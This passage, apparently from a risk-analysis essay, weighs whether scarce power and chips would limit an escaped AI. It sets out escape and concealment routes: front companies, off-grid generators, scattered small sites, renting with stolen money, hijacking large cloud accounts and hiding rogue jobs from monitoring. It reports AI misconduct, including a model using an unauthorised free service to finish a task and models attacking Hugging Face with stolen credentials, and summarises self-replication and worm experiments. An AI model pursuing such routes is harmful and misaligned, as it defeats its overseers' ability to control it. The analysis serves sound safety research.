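An AI with money could get most of this through intermediaries. A specialist developer can find the land, manage the permits and hire the builders, while lawyers set up the company and people with real names sign for it. A 100 MW project wouldn't look large in the Texas queue, where some 1,800 projects total 438 GW, an average of about 240 MW each. None of these steps is designed to find out whether the final customer is an AI, so the purpose might stay secret even though the site appeared in public records. But intermediaries can't remove the wait of four to ten years, and throughout it the company would have to answer questions about its finances and its tenant.

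**10 MW** is the demand of a small data centre, or of a factory with heavy machinery. Virginia's data centres need 16.6 GW of grid power in 2026, according to S&P Global, so a 10 MW site would add 0.06%. It is well below the 50 MW in JLL's Virginia figure and the 100 MW in Dominion's warning. The local utility would still need to know how much power the customer wanted and would probably have to install equipment, and a company would have to sign the contract. A new building would need permits and inspections, while an industrial building that already had a strong power supply would need fewer. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for a new building, and less for an existing one.

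At this size, the chips might attract more attention than the electricity. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that a broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, and this site's chips would cost more than twice as much. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the 2,400 chips in that order among those allegedly diverted to China. Several smaller orders through different companies might avoid an inspection, but each one would involve more people who could tell each other what they had seen.

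A 0.5 MW site would hold about 60 servers and fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. It would draw about as much power as a very large shop. Many buildings already have a supply of that size, so there may be no new connection for the utility to study. Someone would have to sign a lease and an electricity contract. An inspector may come to check new wiring or cooling equipment, but would be looking for fire risks. A small company with a plausible line of business could do all of this, perhaps within months.

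The chips would cost about $12.5 million, a large purchase for a new tenant but a very small sale for the chip industry. The same half megawatt could power three full racks of GB300s, the newest hardware, which would be enough for about 12,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The site would be poor for training, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would take around 20 years.

### Generating power off the grid

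One way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to generate power on site, as legitimate companies already do. The Belfer Center reports that where demand exceeds what the grid can supply, some developers install many gas-burning engines or buy directly from private power producers. KPMG, which surveyed 100 senior leaders, also describes technology companies turning to on-site power to avoid delays of up to four years.

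The law leaves room for obtaining new power in secret. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says that a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside its connection process, though the site might still have to register with the state's utility commission. A site that keeps a grid connection for its own power plant gains much less, since connecting a plant can take years. Fortune (2026) cites Berkeley Lab research that found that American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially. In the PJM grid region the average was over eight years, according to an analysis by the research organisation RMI reported in Quartz (2026).

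Leaving the grid means that fuel has to reach the site. Suppose that diesel generators turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A litre of diesel holds about 36 megajoules (MJ), and a 10 MW site uses 10 MJ every second, so it burns

10 ÷ (0.4 × 36) ≈ 0.7 litres per second,

or 60,000 litres a day. That is two road tankers every day of the year. A 100 MW site would need 20 a day, while a 0.5 MW site would need one about every ten days. Natural gas avoids the lorries but requires a pipeline, a contract with the company that runs it and, for engines of any size, usually a permit for the exhaust. Solar panels need no fuel, but they produce on average perhaps a quarter of their rated output. At about two hectares per rated megawatt, a 10 MW site would need some 80 hectares of panels, plus batteries for the night, and satellites could easily see them.

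Off-grid power weakens the argument from scarcity most at around 10 MW, where it could save an AI a year or more of dealing with the utility, though the AI would have to deal with a fuel supplier and an environmental regulator instead. At 0.5 MW an AI would hardly need off-grid power. At 100 MW it replaces one very noticeable project with another, and the generators may take a long time to arrive.

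Data centres can accept provisional connections whose power the utility may interrupt when the grid is under strain, according to Fortune, and ERCOT offers a similar arrangement. An escaped AI could tolerate these interruptions better than a bank or most other customers, because it could resume work when the power came back.

### What chip smuggling shows

Smuggling provides the best evidence on whether people can acquire AI chips in secret. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

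Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. For diversion, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. For resale, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each one handled, which gave 700,000. Each estimate is a partial check on the other, but both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed. For the diversion estimate, the researchers assumed that reporters and authorities have found about 25% of the diverted computing power. They considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

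| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, based its estimate on that of CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia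 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, the servers sent to China in those few weeks held about 16,000 chips, more than the 10 MW site would need.

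AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the scheme began around October 2023. Prosecutors announced charges about 29 months later, in March 2026. One of the three defendants pleaded guilty in October, while another, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* says that company auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already left for China. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the buyer and the public indictment, so the authorities became suspicious less than 29 months after the scheme began.

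Other cases vary in size and in how far they have got.

- The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns an alleged order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in October 2023. Charges again came in March 2026.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to press reporting that Epoch AI cites. No court has found that the rest went to China.
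- In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had reached China, EconoTimes reports. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees, according to Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*.
- In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.
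- A Florida case, which the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced, led to charges against four people. Epoch AI's list gives 400 older A100 chips, equal to about 126 H100s, a quarter of what the 0.5 MW site would hold.

Investigators can evidently find small consignments as well as huge ones. But the record includes only discovered cases, so it doesn't show how long undetected schemes have lasted. Smuggling in general could typically take much longer than two or three years to discover, and some schemes may never be found.

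Smuggling chips was harder in one respect than obtaining them would be for an escaped AI, because smugglers had to get them past export controls. A front company could buy chips and use them in the United States without an export licence. EconoTimes reports, however, that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

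Smuggling was easier in another respect, because selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so their new owners had little reason to hide them from local authorities or the local utility. The 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would draw about half a gigawatt, and there is no evidence in the smuggling record that anyone had to conceal that demand from the Chinese grid. The cases therefore show that people can divert very large numbers of chips, but are weak evidence that anyone could run those chips at a single secret site.

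Smuggling also relied on people who knew what they were doing and expected to profit. An AI would need helpers too, whether or not they knew what they were involved in, and helpers can inform investigators. The contractor who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case has agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals, so a purchase that goes unnoticed this year may still be discovered later.

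### The scale at which scarcity binds

Premise 2 is false at 0.5 MW. The chips are a negligible share of world production and the building may already have enough power, so an AI would mainly need money and a few people, willing or unwitting. The premise is largely true at 100 MW on crowded grids such as those of Texas and Northern Virginia, where an AI might disguise the purpose of a site but couldn't hide the site or get it connected quickly. The dividing line is probably somewhere between 10 and 50 MW. At the lower end of that range, an AI with $250 million and a convincing company might get the chips and power within a year or two, so relying on scarcity to stop it would be rash.

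An AI could try to spread its hardware across many small sites instead of using one large one. Twenty sites of 0.5 MW would provide 10 MW without a large power connection, but they would also require twenty leases and involve twenty sets of people who might notice something. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The AI could survive the loss of a site if nothing found there revealed the others. It could also run separate copies of itself at each site with little loss of performance. Training across sites would suffer more, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and data connections between buildings are far slower than those within one.

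The power an AI needs could also fall while it waits for a grid connection. An AI that asked for 100 MW in Texas today would be lucky to get it by 2028. By the end of that year, on the earlier estimate, work that now takes 100 MW might need only 1 to 20 MW, provided that the AI could switch to better models and new chips. The AI would then have waited for a larger site than it needed, when a smaller one might not have had to join the queue. An AI that wanted 100 MW before 2028 would have to take it from someone who already had it.

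## Taking over data-centre capacity that already has power

The owner of a working data centre has already waited for the grid connection, bought the transformers, installed the cooling and obtained the chips. An AI that gains the use of those chips gets all of this at once, so queues for power in Texas or Virginia don't slow it down, and somebody else pays for the electricity. For large machines, premise 3 therefore depends on whether an AI could gain and keep the use of enough of them without the owner or the paying customer objecting.

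The AI might hardly change a site's power draw. If it displaces another job, the chips stay busy. If it uses idle chips, the draw rises, but only within what the grid connection already allows. Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling, and says that such sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. That leaves 4 to 8 GW unused. Ten thousand H100s would need about 10 MW, at most 0.25% of that.

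An AI couldn't use all of that slack. Some machines are under repair, and others are free only briefly between jobs. But a copy of a model can save its work and resume later on a different machine, so it could use even short gaps. A power meter might still record a change in the pattern of power use.

### Who has the chips

The usual figure for the world's stock of AI chips is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which covers sales through the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the total in this unit, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a count of frontier AI chips and say that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The number of physical chips is different, because Epoch AI converts each type by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s.

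Many of those chips weren't yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on whether chips take two quarters or one to go from sale to service. The rest were presumably in transit, with server makers or in unfinished buildings, so an AI looking for chips that already had power couldn't have used them.

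The total is also a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which means about 13.5 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. If sales kept growing in 2026 at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Bogaart and colleagues report, manufacturers will have added about 34 million more by the end of December, bringing the total to more than 50 million.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to Chinese buyers. The true Chinese total is higher, because this figure leaves out smuggled chips. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. These gaps matter less for a takeover than for a search for a hidden site, because an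 owner whom researchers can't name still knows what it has bought.

The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. One chip can therefore have an owner, one or two cloud companies, a customer, and an employee of that customer who decides what runs on it. The owner may know only that the chip is being rented. An unauthorised job could last longer under this arrangement, because each party can assume that one of the others knows what the job is.

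Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The table uses its central estimates. SpaceXAI is the former xAI. Its Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of.

| | H100-equivalents | Share taken by 1,000 | Share taken by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
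| World, sold through 2025 | 20.2 million | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| World, running at end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 0.006–0.008% | 0.06–0.08% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Colossus 2 (2026) | 1.48 million | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.2% | 1.6% |

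The estimates for single companies are uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The estimates are also going out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic. If that happened, the shares for those two companies are now about a quarter of what the table gives.

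The five developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, to systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media, and to work on images, biology and robotics. People who run advertising clusters presumably think less about escaped AIs than people at Anthropic do.

The newest racks run agents much better than H100s do, so an AI that seized 1,000 H100-equivalents of new hardware could do far more with it than with 1,000 actual H100s.

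### Renting with real or stolen money

The simplest way to get the use of a chip is to pay for it. What big customers spend gives a rough idea of the price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it averaged 1 million over the year, the price was:

$16 billion ÷ (1 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour.

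Hourly prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, which would bring this to around $2.40. Anthropic may be paying much more. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Attributing the full amount to Colossus 1 gives $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, so the real price is lower. A small customer without a track record would probably also pay more than $2.40, so the costs in this table are best read as minimums.

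| H100-equivalents rented | Per day | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | $460 | $14,000 | $170,000 |
| 1,000 | $58,000 | $1.8 million | $21 million |
| 10,000 | $580,000 | $18 million | $210 million |

Renting 1,000 chips for a year costs nearly as much as buying them for $25 million. But a renter doesn't have to find a building, obtain a transformer or smuggle the chips, and can start with one server and add more as money comes in.

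An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and can run about 1.4 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each copy would have to earn about $1.70 an hour to cover its rent. A copy of a top model would have to earn $19 to $98 an hour, based on the earlier hardware estimates, though newer chips would reduce both figures a lot. Many people earn more than that for work that AI models now do well, so an AI could plausibly support itself.

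So far, attempts by AIs to make money or run a business have gone badly. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. At $2.40 per GPU per hour, $5,000 would rent a server with eight H100s for about 11 days, and an escaped AI that did no better would then have no hardware to run on. In an Andon Labs experiment, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

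These results are from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may be better at business. They are also little evidence about theft, which current models may be better at than commerce. GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox without human input, and the web pages it made could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Stolen files can contain passwords and payment details.

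Stolen money doesn't last as long as earned money, because the victim or the bank eventually notices and reverses the payment, leaving the cloud company with an unpaid bill. Until then, the company treats the AI as an ordinary customer. How closely anyone looks at that customer presumably depends on the size of the order and on any identity checks the law requires. An account that spends $460 a day is unremarkable, but a supplier asked for $18 million worth of chips a month would want a contract with a named company and some evidence that the company could pay.

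There may also be too few chips available to rent for a large order. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply in 2026. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. That would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, but it includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers. A newcomer could rent a few servers fairly easily in this market, but to get 10,000 chips at short notice it would have to outbid companies that spend billions. The shortage of chips to rent, rather than the grid, therefore limits the AI here.

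### Hijacked accounts

If an AI takes over a customer's cloud account, the customer pays for the computing it uses. How soon the customer notices depends partly on the contract. Some customers pay by the hour, so an intruder's jobs appear on the bill. Others reserve a fixed number of chips for months or years. The AI's jobs don't change their bill, but may delay the customer's own jobs.

If an AI rented one extra server in the name of a small firm that normally spends $20,000 a month on computing, the firm's bill would rise by 70%, and the firm would notice when the bill arrived, if not before. The extra spending would be harder to spot in a very large customer's bill. Anthropic reportedly spent about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A thousand H100-equivalents would add about $5 million a quarter, less than a tenth of one per cent of that, which an accountant could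 easily take for ordinary variation. The biggest customers' accounts are therefore the best to hijack, but those customers also tend to have the best security staff.

An AI that keeps losing stolen hardware after a short time can still do a lot of work, but it can't easily build a successor. If an AI had 1,000 H200s for two weeks before anyone noticed, it could run about 1,400 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together, the copies would work as many hours as one person working full time for about 225 years. With a top model, the figure would be something like 4 to 20 years. The same two weeks would be almost worthless for training, because the chips would perform only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

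OpenAI's models took the first step in July 2026, when they used stolen credentials in an attack on Hugging Face. They were presumably still running on the servers OpenAI was using to test them. If so, the attack needed no AI chips at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could end it by shutting down the test.

To turn an intrusion like this into a full escape, a model would need a copy of its weights and a machine with enough AI chips to hold them. Transferring the weights is quick, since 500 GB takes a little over eight minutes at one gigabyte per second. Getting access to them is harder, at least at some companies. According to 80,000 Hours, two people have to approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rogue model there would have to deceive or persuade someone. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026. These rules don't help when a model's weights are already public,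 because an AI can download them.

### The developer's own servers

In an internal rogue deployment, the AI already runs in a data centre, so it doesn't have to break into one. Developers use their own models as programmers and research assistants, and let them start computing jobs. With the cooperation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined what the models could do with that access in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. 80,000 Hours calls it the first systematic study of the question.

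As part of the work, David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a malicious Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorised deployment. METR concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly start a small one. An agent could get roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for could, and the deployment Rein had in mind could run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

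Keeping the operation going was harder. A suspicious company could compare cloud logs, billing records, network traffic and the agent's own transcripts, so the agent would have to keep them all consistent. METR found that agents made obvious mistakes and sometimes drew attention to themselves. Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and they could barely tell which were which. He expected a rogue model trying to achieve anything significant to be caught within days, or weeks at most. It might do some damage first, but he thought staff would find and undo most of it.

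A model might seek extra computing power for an ordinary reason, such as finishing a task, without any larger plan. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus noted that only the answers would be scored, so it searched the internet for somebody offering a free model and used that without authorisation.

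METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of early 2026 but less so about later ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, set a new record on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The main protection METR found was that the agents were weak at long plans that need good judgement and allow few mistakes, and AI companies are working hard to remove that weakness. However, Anthropic has been fixing the problems that Rein found, and METR intended to repeat the exercise later in 2026.

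A rogue deployment would be easier to hide at a developer with many chips. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so 1,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 0.1% of the research half at the end of that year. In 2024, at least, most of the research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs. An unauthorized job would be harder to notice among the many experiments that people start and abandon every day. Permissions are probably a tighter limit, since an agent that helps a junior researcher can start only small jobs, while one that helps the manager of a large training run might be able to start much bigger ones.

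### Costly chips and attentive owners

One argument that premise 3 holds for large machines is that companies are less likely to lose track of AI chips than of anything else they own. Epoch AI estimates that demand for the output of AI models has been growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers have taken limits on their use of AI services as signs of a shortage, and that customers were still asking for more chips after TSMC announced up to $56 billion of spending on new capacity in 2026. Engineers who are waiting for chips want to know who has them. A thousand missing H100-equivalents also cost somebody $58,000 a day, and companies soon assign someone to an unpaid bill of that size.

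The argument that a company would notice the lost capacity is very strong for 10,000 H100-equivalents. That would have been 0.6% to 1.6% of the total computing capacity of each of the five developers in the table at the end of 2025. It would cost over $200 million a year, and its loss would probably prevent some team from running an experiment it had been promised. A company is less likely to notice the loss of a single server within a few days, especially if it normally leaves some machines idle. A large cloud customer might take weeks to question the use of a thousand chips, though a medium-sized company would surely notice sooner.

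The people who notice may also misunderstand what they have found. An engineer who finds an unexplained job will probably assume a colleague forgot about it rather than suspect an escaped AI, and may stop the job without investigating further. That frees the chips, but any copies of the AI elsewhere keep running.

Scarcity may even reduce the risk for a while. Epoch AI imagines two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase theirs a third faster than the world as a whole. Within five years they would be using about 80% of it. Hijacking chips from careless owners would become harder because those owners would have fewer of them, but a rogue deployment inside one of the leading developers would have a much larger share of the world's chips within reach.

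These arguments don't apply to an AI that pays its bills, because nobody is missing capacity or owed money, and a cloud company in a tight market welcomes the income. An AI that takes chips without paying will probably be limited to a few servers, or to larger numbers for days or weeks. An AI with $21 million a year, from any source, could rent 1,000 H100-equivalents for as long as its payments cleared, so money limits this route more than electricity does.

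## Spreading across many small devices

Renting chips takes money, and chips in a data centre usually have an owner who wants them back. But people who own televisions, phones and home computers pay for the electricity, leave the devices switched on and rarely check what they are computing. Premise 3 fails for small machines if an AI could gather enough of them to do useful work. That depends on whether a model can copy itself from one machine to the next, and on how much it can do with the hardware there.

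### Experiments in self-replication

To replicate itself, an AI has to get into another machine, put its weights and agent program there, and start the copy. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models on the separate parts of this task in its RepliBench benchmark, and none could yet do all of them. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website. They struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to them.

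By May 2026, several models could, when told to, break into a server and set up a working copy of a model in a laboratory. Palisade Research tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* by giving an agent the address of a server with one deliberately simple security flaw. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller downloadable model running on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU.

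The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model that the researchers had supplied instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and passed through three more in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

The researchers had set up those four machines for the agent to find, each with a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and break into. Real servers also tend to have defences that the test servers lacked.

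A worm built at the University of Toronto needs fewer GPUs because most of its copies don't run a model. (A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another.) The worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), uses a downloadable model that fits on one 80 GB A100. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On other machines, such as small internet-connected devices, it installs only the agent program, which sends its questions to a GPU machine the worm already controls.

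The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, five of which represented machines with GPUs. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of the 33, or 61.8%. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, but the copies kept trying. Once a copy had control of a machine, it installed the agent program 88% of the time.

The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted flaw and none ran software that looks for intruders. A shared pool of GPUs also ran the model for all the worm's copies, so the worm didn't have to install its own in these runs. The researchers tested installation separately on real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

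Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, but disabling every machine with a GPU would, because the remaining copies would have no model to query. A worm of this design can reach many devices, but it still depends on a smaller number of powerful machines.

### Anthropic's TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether an AI could run without data-centre GPUs. In the study, published by Anthropic on 12 October, they connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, so no single box could hold the model. Together the boxes produced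 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

The researchers also tested small models on unfamiliar hardware. One with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 hardware types, whereas ordinary malware can't work out how to use a device its author didn't plan for. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate on the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

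Zhou and Freeman tested the full cycle of copying on eight cloud machines, which ran software that imitates Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other downloadable model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

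The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the researchers treat the success rate as an upper bound. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the study also acknowledges as a limitation that the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server instead. The model it left running on them must therefore have been smaller.

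Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers launched the agents with their own software, told them to spread, and left the target machines unlocked. Zhou and Freeman agree that nobody has yet built a complete replicator of this kind.

The instruction to spread matters least to the question of physical limits, because an escaped AI that was already trying to spread wouldn't need one. The open port matters more, because the test doesn't show how many real devices are as easy to enter. The separate server matters most because, as in the Toronto worm, the most demanding reasoning took place on a machine with far more memory than a household gadget has.

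### Models that fit on household devices

GLM-5.2 is very large by household standards. Even a trimmed version has about 636 billion parameters, which take up 318 GB at 4 bits each. If a TV box could spare 3 GB, the weights alone would fill 106 boxes. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running this version on four desktop AI machines connected by a very fast network switch. The cluster produced about 22 tokens per second.

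Even the small models in Anthropic's projection wouldn't fit in one TV box. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters needs 4.5 GB and one with 30 billion needs 15 GB. The box has 4 GB for everything, including Android. A replicator of that size would have to run on better computers or split itself across several boxes.

The models that fit on cheap devices are much weaker. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home-automation board with 4 GB of memory while the board kept doing its usual job. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second. It correctly turned a request to dim a light to "about a third" into the number 33, but it also issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A 4-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the board could spare. Recent flagship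 phones are only slightly faster. *gemma 4 e2b hexagon* (2026) reports 15.3 tokens per second for one of the smallest Gemma 4 models on a phone chip.

Gaming computers are far more useful to an AI. In *Gemma 4 26B on a consumer GPU*, a user reports running the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 137.7 tokens per second on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, about 350 times the speed of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes. But the model scored only 45% on the part of a tool-use test that requires several exchanges in a row, and an agent breaking into computers would need far more exchanges than that.

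### The power draw of 77,000 TV boxes

Suppose that an AI wanted 2,000 tokens per second, a plausible output for one busy data-centre chip, and had only TV boxes like Anthropic's. Fifteen boxes produce 0.39 tokens per second, so each contributes 0.026, and the AI would need

2,000 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 77,000 boxes.

If each box draws 5 W, the total is 385 kW, the average draw of about 320 households. A data-centre chip would do the same work on 1 to 1.4 kW, so the boxes use roughly 300 times as much electricity. But the bill would be split among many customers. Each box would use about as much power as an LED bulb, or 0.4% of a household's average draw, and cost around $4 a year to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

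The table shows the same calculation for the other devices, assuming 5 W for each board or phone, 400 W for a gaming computer and 200 W for a desktop AI machine.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Devices needed for 2,000 per second | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 | 77,000 | 385 kW |
| One home-automation board | Gemma 3, 1 billion | 13 | 150 | 0.8 kW |
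| One flagship phone | Gemma 4, smallest type | 15 | 130 | 0.7 kW |
| One gaming computer | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 138 | 15 | 6 kW |
| Four desktop AI machines | GLM-5.2, trimmed | 22 | 360 | 70 kW |

These comparisons are crude because the 2,000 tokens come from a chip that serves many tasks at once, while the speeds in the table are for a single task. If each TV box held a few of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, 14 of the 15 boxes were idle at any moment. Fifteen tasks at different stages could then have kept them all busy, which would have cut the requirement to about 5,000 boxes and 26 kW.

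However, 2,000 tokens per second is low for new hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for a rack of GB200s comes to about 5,600 per chip, even when running Kimi K2.6, a far larger model than Gemma. Matching that estimate at Anthropic's measured speed would take more than 210,000 boxes. The 5 W figure is also a guess, and a box that was already on would add less than its full draw.

The choice of device makes a bigger difference than any of these corrections. If an AI had 15 gaming computers, 77,000 TV boxes would add little to what it could do. But a gaming computer is easier to notice. Running at 400 W day and night, it would add a third to an average household's electricity use, or about $350 a year, and its fans would be audible when nobody was playing. An AI could run each computer for only a few hours a night, but it would then need more of them.

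### Slow connections between devices

The chips inside a server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. A home internet connection might upload 2.5 megabytes (20 megabits) per second, and a message between distant homes might take 50 milliseconds to arrive.

For a model spread over several homes, the delay between devices matters more than the amount of data sent. The model can't begin a new token until the previous one has passed through every device in the chain. With 15 devices and a 50-millisecond delay at each step, a token takes at least 0.75 seconds, however fast the devices are. With the 106 boxes that the trimmed GLM-5.2 would need, it takes more than 5 seconds. Running many tasks at once raises the total output but doesn't make any single task faster.

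The chain also breaks whenever a device drops out. If each device were available 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 15 would be intact 86% of the time and a chain of 106 only 34%. Keeping spare copies of each part of the model would help, but would require more devices.

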